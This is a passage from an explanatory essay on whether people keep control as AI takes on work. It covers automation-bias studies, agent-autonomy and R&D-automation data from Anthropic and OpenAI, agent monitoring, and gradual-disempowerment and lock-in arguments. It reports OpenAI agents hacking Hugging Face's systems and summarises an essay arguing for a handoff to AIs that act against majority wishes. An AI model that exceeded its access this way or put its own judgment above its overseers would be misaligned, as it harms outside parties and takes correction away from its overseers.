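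They managed this without knowing about the fault. They had listened to the caller and could look up much of the family's history themselves, so a wrong score often clashed with something they already knew. An error in data available only to the tool would have been much harder to notice. The fault also did not affect cases at random, which makes it a less reliable test than a planted error.

More recent evidence suggests that such tools can improve outcomes as well. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score. Children went to hospital with injuries less often when the workers had access to the score. This is more persuasive than a rise in agreement with the algorithm would be, because injuries can be counted without assuming that either the algorithm or the workers judged the risk correctly.

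### When people catch the machine's errors

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across different tasks. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

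How the combination compared with the better of the two working alone depended heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment and when to trust the AI. The average loss came from tasks in which people chose between given options. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text, looked more promising but accounted for only about a tenth of the results.

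The heart-sound experiment fits only the first half of this pattern. In the first block, physicians and program together did worse than the program alone. From the second block on, the physicians were better than the program, so the second half of the pattern predicts that the combination would beat the physicians alone. Instead it did worse than they had done unaided, most likely because they had heard that the program was 96% accurate and had learned to trust it when it was good; such experience helps people judge a machine only while the machine stays the same.

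In nearly all of the pooled experiments, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. In MASAI, by contrast, the AI mainly decided where radiologists should focus their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and in colonoscopy, where AI points out possible growths during the examination. Both are narrow visual tasks in which a doctor can look again at the spot the AI flagged. They are weak grounds for expecting the same benefit from AI that writes a plausible summary of a 60-page file.

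A reviewer needs evidence to check the machine's answer against. Allegheny's staff had the phone call, the better judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and Sweden's radiologists had the scan itself. Cigna's doctors, according to the former employees, had only the list of denials. The heart-sound physicians could replay the recording as often as they liked, but still accepted 42% of the wrong answers in the last block. Access to the evidence is therefore not enough if reviewers cannot learn whether they or the machine is usually right.

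Reviewers tend to learn about some of their mistakes more than others. A radiologist who calls a woman back soon finds out whether it was a false alarm, but a cancer she missed may take two years to appear, and another doctor may find it. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about one held in jail who would have caused no trouble. An insurer hears about wrongful denials from the patients who appeal, and may not hear about the rest. Reviewers in all these fields can therefore become good at correcting one kind of machine error while missing the other kind for years.

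## Whether people hand over more as time passes: software, AI research and personal advice

Most of the studies of doctors, judges and caseworkers compared people with and without a machine, so they can't show whether people hand over more than they did a year ago. That requires repeating the same measurement over time on comparable work. Few such series exist, and AI companies produced most of them from their own records. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies."

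### Programmers and their agents

Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's agent for programmers, Claude Code, asks permission before each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval and interrupt it while it works. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on millions of interactions to study how people use these controls. It measures "turns", which run from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

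| Measure | First value | Second value | What the two values compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | about 45 seconds | about 45 seconds | Successive months up to early 2026 |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | Autumn 2025 and early January 2026 |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |
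| Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and experienced users |

The longest turns got longer until mid-January and then shortened somewhat, while the typical turn did not get longer. Anthropic suggests that new users changed the mix, since the total number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. A series that covers a few months and has already reversed once is weak evidence of a trend. Turn length is also a poor measure of how much people hand over, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

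The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff is more informative. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. People who correct a tool less often because it makes fewer mistakes haven't lost control.

The figures for automatic approval and interruptions compare users with different amounts of experience, not different dates. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Programmers who distrusted the agent probably never got that far. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from cautious users dropping out, but measuring how much would require following the same people over time. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have changed a default setting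 they had never liked.

### From approving to interrupting

A programmer is in the loop if she approves each of an agent's actions in advance, and on the loop if she watches the agent and can stop it. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions to fix a bug. If she has to approve each one, most of the requests will be to open a file or run a test, and she may soon stop reading them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests, but a high approval rate, like a low override rate, is little evidence of how carefully they check. With automatic approval, she can use the same attention to follow the work and step in when the agent starts to rewrite the wrong part of the program. She would interrupt the agent more often, and may well have more effective control than before.

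This only works if she is watching, notices the problem in time and can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight that an interruption can't undo. Approving only those eight would be much less tiring for a person than approving all 1,000, if the software can recognise them.

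Interruptions aren't always a sign of vigilance either. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Interrupting 9% of turns is impressive if 10% needed it but poor if 30% did, and nobody knows how many did.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. The user then makes a real decision, but between options the agent drew up. So mediation can increase even when an agent consults its user carefully.

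When the customers' agents worked on the simplest tasks, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The figures come from a single period, so they don't show a trend, but they suggest that human involvement would fall if companies gave agents harder work.

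The best independent data over time still comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review of code changes became less common as AI use grew. Programmers moving from approving an agent's work to interrupting it might explain part of this decline, since the programmer responsible for a change may have watched the agent write it, though no second person reviewed it. Programmers are also unusually well placed to hand work to AI, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the same habits may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

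### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Researchers at AI companies write a lot of code, decide which ideas to test and work out what the results mean. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of this work Claude does. It uses a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a human.

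By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, including the 26% that Claude led, so about two thirds was still collaboration under close direction. None of the work had reached AL5.

"Leads" is a strong word for AL4, since the human sets the task and can reject the result. The human is a bit like a homeowner who hires a builder for a new kitchen and checks the work every evening. The builder makes nearly all the decisions, but the homeowner still gets the kitchen she wanted if she knows enough to notice what is wrong with it. The index measures how often people delegate in this way, but not how well they supervise.

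Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. Agents leave long written records, whereas two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave none, which could bias the ratings toward Claude. If that bias stayed constant, 26% would be too high but the increase could still be genuine. If staff began to document Claude's work more thoroughly between February and August, some of the increase would come from better records. A rise of this size is unlikely to come from record-keeping alone. Outsiders could check by having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without telling them the dates.

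Claude's share can also rise without anyone handing over a task. Suppose people on a team lead all 100 of its monthly tasks, and Claude then starts leading another 35 that nobody had time for before. Claude's share rises from zero to 35/135, or 26%, though people still lead 100 tasks. The published figures don't separate new work from work that people handed over, and a company whose output is growing quickly probably has a lot of both.

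Code is easier to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But this overstates Claude's share of the research. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation, considered a case in which AI multiplies code output by *M* and coding used to take up a share β of researchers' time. A standard production function then gives

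increase in a researcher's output = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done. METR's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and it would fall further if the new code is just longer. The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out any speedup from AI in the rest of the job.

### An outside look at Anthropic

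METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In a report of 5 November, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and its rough estimate that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up the work by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

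The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. An earlier METR trial with programmers had found a similar gap between how fast they thought they worked and their measured speed.

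METR's findings are the closest thing to an independent check on the claim that people still direct the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence contains.

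### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that "people still set our research priorities", and that people choose which findings to follow up and whether to expand, halt or release a system.

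Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this measures running time, not what a human would have produced in that time. An agent that spends all night failing at a task adds to the total. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

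OpenAI sorted what the agents wrote into six kinds of research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of experiments had also grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. This fits the statement that people set the priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines. Agents could therefore greatly influence priorities even if planning made up a tiny share of their tokens.

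The number of human interventions is better evidence. Over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one intervention. People were therefore steering much of the longer work, but nearly half of these tasks could have had no intervention, and an intervention may be as small as supplying a password. OpenAI found that success rates rose between January and July. If interventions on tasks of the same length also become rarer, that would show that people are handing over more, though it would be unclear whether they had stopped checking or had less to correct.

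### Personal advice

Outside work, nobody keeps records of merged code or completed tasks, so researchers have to judge from conversations. Anthropic has repeatedly sorted conversations with Claude by whether the AI collaborates with the user or performs a task directly. In the first count, 57% of conversations were collaborative and 43% were direct performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The collaborative share later fell, then recovered to just over half, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026. Companies that build Claude into their own software still mostly had it perform tasks directly.

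Conversations with the chatbot therefore show no steady movement towards full delegation. But people who collaborate with an AI don't necessarily keep control. Someone who talks through her divorce with it for three hours may end up with different goals, whereas someone who has it translate a letter delegates the whole task and gives up very little control.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this second kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

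They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into believing that economic needs come before wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't reflect what she thinks. Deferring to the AI doesn't count by itself. Losing a skill doesn't count either unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off.

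Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user values or does afterwards, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable appeared in about one in 300. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones.

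In some of the worst cases, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the answers word for word. Claude's answers included emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Other users addressed the AI as "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Some who had sent drafted messages regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

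Low rates can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If each user had one conversation a week and one in 1,000 was severe, there would be 800,000 severe conversations a week. However, the rate for Claude may not hold for ChatGPT.

Sharma and colleagues also found that potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. For this analysis, they used a different set of conversations, on which users had chosen to give feedback, and counted moderate as well as severe cases. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the researchers are unsure of the cause. Different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

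A change in who gives feedback could have a large effect on the overall rate. As an invented example, suppose 5% of personal conversations and 0.5% of all others show the problem. If personal conversations make up 10% of the feedback, the overall rate is 0.95%. If they rise to 20%, it becomes 1.4%, an increase of almost half, even though the rate within each kind of conversation is the same. More people bringing personal matters to a chatbot would still be worth knowing about, but it is a different finding from people surrendering more of their judgement in each conversation.

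Users also gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to the average one. Companies that train their models on such ratings may therefore encourage the behaviour unintentionally. However, users gave these ratings immediately, before the regrets came. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to be told what to do.

These figures don't measure how often people ask a chatbot for help with decisions. Someone who asks which of two jobs to take, then weighs the answer against what she wants from life, has let AI mediate her decision but would not count as a case of disempowerment. When disempowerment does occur, it fits the goal-based idea of losing control quite well. A user who gets a second date by sending messages scripted by a chatbot has achieved her operational goal, but has possibly lost sight of her ideal of being loved for who she is. This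 can happen without the chatbot gaining any control over her life.

### Who can still change course

AI mediates more of the work at both companies than it did at the start of 2026. None of these series measures effective control directly. Measuring it would require a record of what people wanted, whether they got it, and whether the work changed when they changed their minds. People have probably handed over many operational goals in AI research, and some tactical ones. There is little evidence about strategic goals beyond the companies' own statements.

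How Anthropic supervises its agents gives some idea of what people can still notice. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion of their decisions. Reviewing each one for a second would take around 280,000 hours, a month's work for some 1,700 people. So software checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those transcripts reach a person.

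So the people in charge control the agents mainly by choosing what the monitors look for, much as the Chicago exchange chose in advance when to stop trading. This can work, but readers can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through, and Anthropic has published these figures only once.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that on 20 July, after its agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The company later restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI could still change course and stop its agents, even though it had lost control over what they were doing.

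On 7 August OpenAI restricted its new model Astra further, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But they used 17.2% more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. Management could easily steer research away from one model, but slowing research as a whole would have taken a separate decision about the spare chips, because researchers quickly found other uses for them.

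## What the shift would mean for control over the long-term future

In August 2026, OpenAI's agents almost certainly made far more decisions than its managers, but the managers could still steer research away from Astra. The number of decisions machines make would be an equally poor measure of their control over a whole society. People could still set the goals and keep the power to change them if machines made 99% of decisions, from traffic lights to tax refunds. But machines could shape the long-term future with only 1% of decisions if those included the text of a constitution, the choice to go to war and the objectives of the next AI system, which would shape many later decisions.

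### Influence that lasts

Control over the future means lasting influence on which long-run path a society takes and the ability to change course. Suppose a society has adopted a bad arrangement and has the same chance *r* of correcting it every year. The chance that the arrangement lasts *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The chance that it lasts a century is about 1 in 38,000 if *r* is 10%, but about 90% if *r* is 0.1%.

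Lock-in is a state of affairs that later people cannot change in practice, so *r* is close to zero. A society that corrects itself easily can survive many bad decisions, whether people or machines make them. Under lock-in, the harm from a single bad decision may last for centuries.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes lock-in from path dependence, in which past decisions steer later ones. Railways show both. Britain settled a dispute over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Track width is now very hard to change, but few people mind because little else depends on it. Lock-in threatens control over the future when it fixes something that determines many later choices, such as who may vote or what AI systems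 aim for.

People can also cause lock-in deliberately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained on the values of the 1960s. Many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong with them. If these systems had run society ever since, the people of the 1960s would have had enormous control over the future, and everyone born later would have had less. "Human control" can therefore mean either control by each generation in turn or control by whoever is alive when the important systems are built.

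The worst case is permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define as a permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic way to restore that influence. People might still be alive and prosperous. When people delegate decisions to machines, they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, so delegation alone doesn't cause permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it has to explain how all three would fail. The evidence from hospitals, armies and offices is mostly about the earlier step, in which people transfer authority to machines.

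### Goals that no person holds

Paul Christiano described an early version of the worry in 2014. He expected AI to eventually speed up economic growth and push down wages, and thought the two together would probably be good for people. He was more concerned that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future, an effect he called speculative.

Asteroids and shifting continents affect what the world will look like in fifty years without pushing it in any particular direction, whereas people want certain outcomes and keep working towards them. Christiano thought people were almost the only force of this kind. He saw this as a good reason for optimism, because if humanity survives, the world should end up roughly as people want it.

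Automated organisations might become another such force. In Christiano's example, it would be surprising if PepsiCo came to control 30% of the world's resources and spent them on a corporate mission that no human cared about, because the company consists of people who work for other people. A company managed by machines could pursue profit without anyone inside it wanting anything else. Supervision would also get harder. Christiano imagined some of the world's 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, a thousand for every person alive.

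He expected this change to be gradual. He thought governments and researchers could prevent it more easily than the fall in wages, since prevention would cost less, but he doubted that most people would care enough to try.

In Christiano's account, the danger is that people will give machines goals that are easy to specify, such as profit, and then be unable to replace those goals with what they really wanted. A thousand machine workers per person would not by themselves take control away from anyone, however many decisions they made.

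### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its user asks. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests because people push them to, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

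In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to people who can afford it mostly because they work too. If AI does the work instead, workers get less of the money, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a lasting culture can be. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, this writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can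 now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Rulers have built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

In an invented example, a government collects 100 units of tax, 60 of them from wages. Schools cost 4 units, and closing them would eventually cut wages by a tenth, losing the government 6 units of tax. Even a ruler who cares nothing for children would therefore keep the schools open. If AI companies came to pay 97 of the 100 units and wages provided the other 3, closing the schools would save 4 units and lose only 0.3.

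But if AI also makes the government ten times richer, the schools cost 4 units out of 1,000, and a little goodwill or fear of the voters is enough to keep them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens may therefore keep their schools even if they lose their economic leverage, but they would then depend on the government's continued goodwill.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would protect people from another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on employers but more on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against limits to AI.

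People might experience this as prosperity. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy, culture or the state is going. The paper compares them to Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whom now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before, yet have little influence within the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

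Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process could begin before AI systems compete with people directly. At first, people who work with AI would compete with people who don't. If those who work with AI are more productive, but the AI has distorted the values they express, important work could drift away from human values while people still take part in all of it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

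The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Tom Davidson largely disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds the argument convincing only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't pursue what people want, or if a few people end up with power rather than no one. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

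Davidson points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives people no obvious reason to let AI systems own property, since a person can let an AI manage her money and still own it. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could run more copies until wages fell to the cost of running a copy. Governments could also tax AI income and give the proceeds to people.

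Defenders of the paper reply that ownership may not last. The English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who live entirely on investments can't replace lost savings by working, as workers can, so they depend more heavily on the state to protect their property. Someone can also be entitled to an income without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects customs in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them.

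However, British kings didn't lose their powers through unnoticed drift. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and their successors had good reason to give way. A similar transfer to AI would look more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

Davidson's reply on ownership is a persuasive argument that some humans would keep control, but it is less reassuring for people who own very little. If twenty families owned the AI economy, humans would still be in control, but most people would have lost the influence they had because they were needed.

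Davidson expects human customers to keep AI-generated cultural content in check, because people who consume exploitative content will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are doing well. But culture also shapes what customers want, so companies that produce most of it could change the preferences that are supposed to restrain them.

He finds it hardest to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power, because a truthful AI could warn them in time. Defenders suggest that government systems might serve the institution rather than its leader. They add that a leader might knowingly let AI take over later in exchange for a century of wealth and power. Neither scenario seems likely enough to be the default outcome, but the second shows that a warning isn't enough if the person who receives it doesn't care about the distant future.

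Davidson also constructs a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty companies develop leading models, and hundreds of others adapt and sell them. Most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who want the truth can still buy a truthful assistant, but they tend to use AI less and found fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Claude users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which slightly supports this scenario.

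Jedlička objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse and pay little attention to feedback that would slow it down. Technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12. In 2023, Hollywood's writers used collective bargaining and a strike to demand rules on AI. Political systems may also react differently from one another, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is less likely than a mixture of conflicts, reversals and local successes.

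Jedlička acknowledges that the loom-breakers had little lasting effect. His objection still makes permanent, worldwide disempowerment less plausible, and it fits Davidson's point that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People have the most leverage before AI can replace them, when many may not yet see a reason to use that leverage.

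### Whether people ever steered the future

All these arguments depend on people having some control to lose, but that control was already limited before AI. Nobody chose the industrial revolution or planned the internet's effect on newspapers. Even a majority of voters in a democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a particular data centre, and certainly not quickly, because the law protects the company.

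Companies and markets have also long combined people and machines. Vinding's book excerpt *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist, made up of many people working with software and vast stores of knowledge. Intel, for example, uses computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that design the next chips. No single employee could do this or even follow the whole process.

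Naam mainly argued that such feedback doesn't necessarily run out of control, citing Intel and Google, which grew more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents worked on better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. These arguments about growth also support the baseline objection that if people already live among superhuman systems that nobody fully directs, AI may only add more such systems.

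In a separate post, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding warns that "dominated" can mean many things. For example, an elected government is mostly in power, but even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. If voters could dismiss an AI system with the powers of an elected government, they might have about as much control as they do now.

People have sometimes changed course after seeing where they were heading, although the objection is right that humanity has never had continuous, deliberate control over its future. Governments outlawed slavery and agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Slavery had lasted for millennia before it was outlawed, so the chance of correction in any one year can be very low without being zero.

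AI could reduce that chance in a way that Intel can't. Intel's engineers can resign, leak documents or vote for politicians who would break up the company, and the company would fail without them. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes in history relied on people and eventually collapsed if they didn't meet basic human needs. An organisation run entirely by AI systems would not depend on people in this way. Its owners could also copy the same system, with the same goals, into thousands of other organisations before a court or parliament reacted.

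Even a partial loss of a weak ability can matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose people have a 2% chance each year of correcting a serious mistake, and dependence on AI reduces it to 0.5%. The chance that the mistake lasts a century rises from 13% to 61%. Someone can therefore accept that people have never had much control over the future and still think that AI threatens an important part of it.

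### Helping people deliberate faster

AI could also make mistakes easier to correct, but faster change could leave people less time to correct them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a future in which a century of progress takes a decade. It attributes part of the difficulty to asymmetric acceleration, in which some things speed up much more than others. At ten times the pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, but the president would still need to sleep.

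Suppose a citizens' assembly used to need 60 days to settle a question, 40 to take in the evidence and 20 to argue about it. If AI cuts the 40 days to 4, the assembly finishes in 24 days, 2.5 times faster. But if technology changes ten times faster, those 24 days bring as much change as 240 days did before, four times what the assembly used to face while settling a question. To keep up, it would have to finish in six days, leaving only two days for argument.

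Better tools could still help a lot. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for each person's interests, and better forecasts of what a policy would do. Forecasts seem especially useful because they could let an assembly start deliberating a year earlier, so it wouldn't need to deliberate any faster. But AI delegates would have to be trustworthy, and more direct democracy might leave the state exposed to AI's influence if AI had already changed what voters want.

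People could also postpone difficult questions until they have a superintelligent AI that shares their goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this wouldn't always work, because some challenges arrive early, some opportunities close early, early decisions set precedents, and some measures take a long time to work. For example, if companies have already claimed most of the resources in space, even an excellent AI adviser may be unable to get them to give anything back.

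### Letting AI decide

Some people would go further and hand decisions to AI. A handoff gives AI systems the final say on a class of decisions, whether people choose this or drift into it. Davidson thinks not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker could increase people's effective control. He may be right under the goal-based definition, provided the AI pursues people's goals and people can still change them.

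In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing control to AIs that would think carefully about ethics, change their values when they found good reasons to, and act on the result even if most people disagreed. The blogger accepts that humans would be "disempowered in some sense", but argues that AI could make better decisions because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Speed could matter in a period of rapid change, when some threats may need a response sooner than any person can give one.

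The essay sets six conditions for handing over most important decisions:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives.
- They are good at moral philosophy, as judged by professional philosophers and by benchmark tests.
- They are willing to revise their values, and don't want to lock them in.
- Their preferences are stable unless they find good reasons to change them, which isn't true of today's models.
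- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
- They have done well at less important decisions, such as running a company, and have advised people on major ones for a time.

The case for AIs that rethink their values rests on how much could be lost through moral mistakes. Suppose a civilisation can support either 1 billion people with a welfare of 10 each or 1,000 billion with a welfare of 1 each. Under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, the small population is worth 10 billion and the large one 1,000 billion, so choosing the small one loses 99% of the possible value. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare, so lives below the threshold count as a loss. With a threshold of 2, the small population is worth 1 × (10 − 2) = 8 billion and the large one 1,000 × (1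 − 2) = −1,000 billion. The best choice under either theory is therefore terrible under the other. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people are unlikely to resolve such questions, and that they would probably ignore the answer if an AI found it.

The essay gives several replies to the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity. Nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more beings than it protects. Giving AIs political rights would then extend the liberal tradition. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what happens in distant space. Democratic participation may also be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions, since people already hand power to representatives and don't let children vote.

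The appeal to digital minds depends on whether they would be conscious, which nobody knows. Even if they were, giving them voting rights would let a company run 10 billion copies of one model and outvote every human on Earth, so political power would go to whoever could afford the most copies. Bentham's Bulldog wants strict rules on who may build such AIs, and suggests requiring the leading companies' models to agree on a plan before governments hand over power. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to impose its interests, but models trained on much the same material might all make the same mistake.

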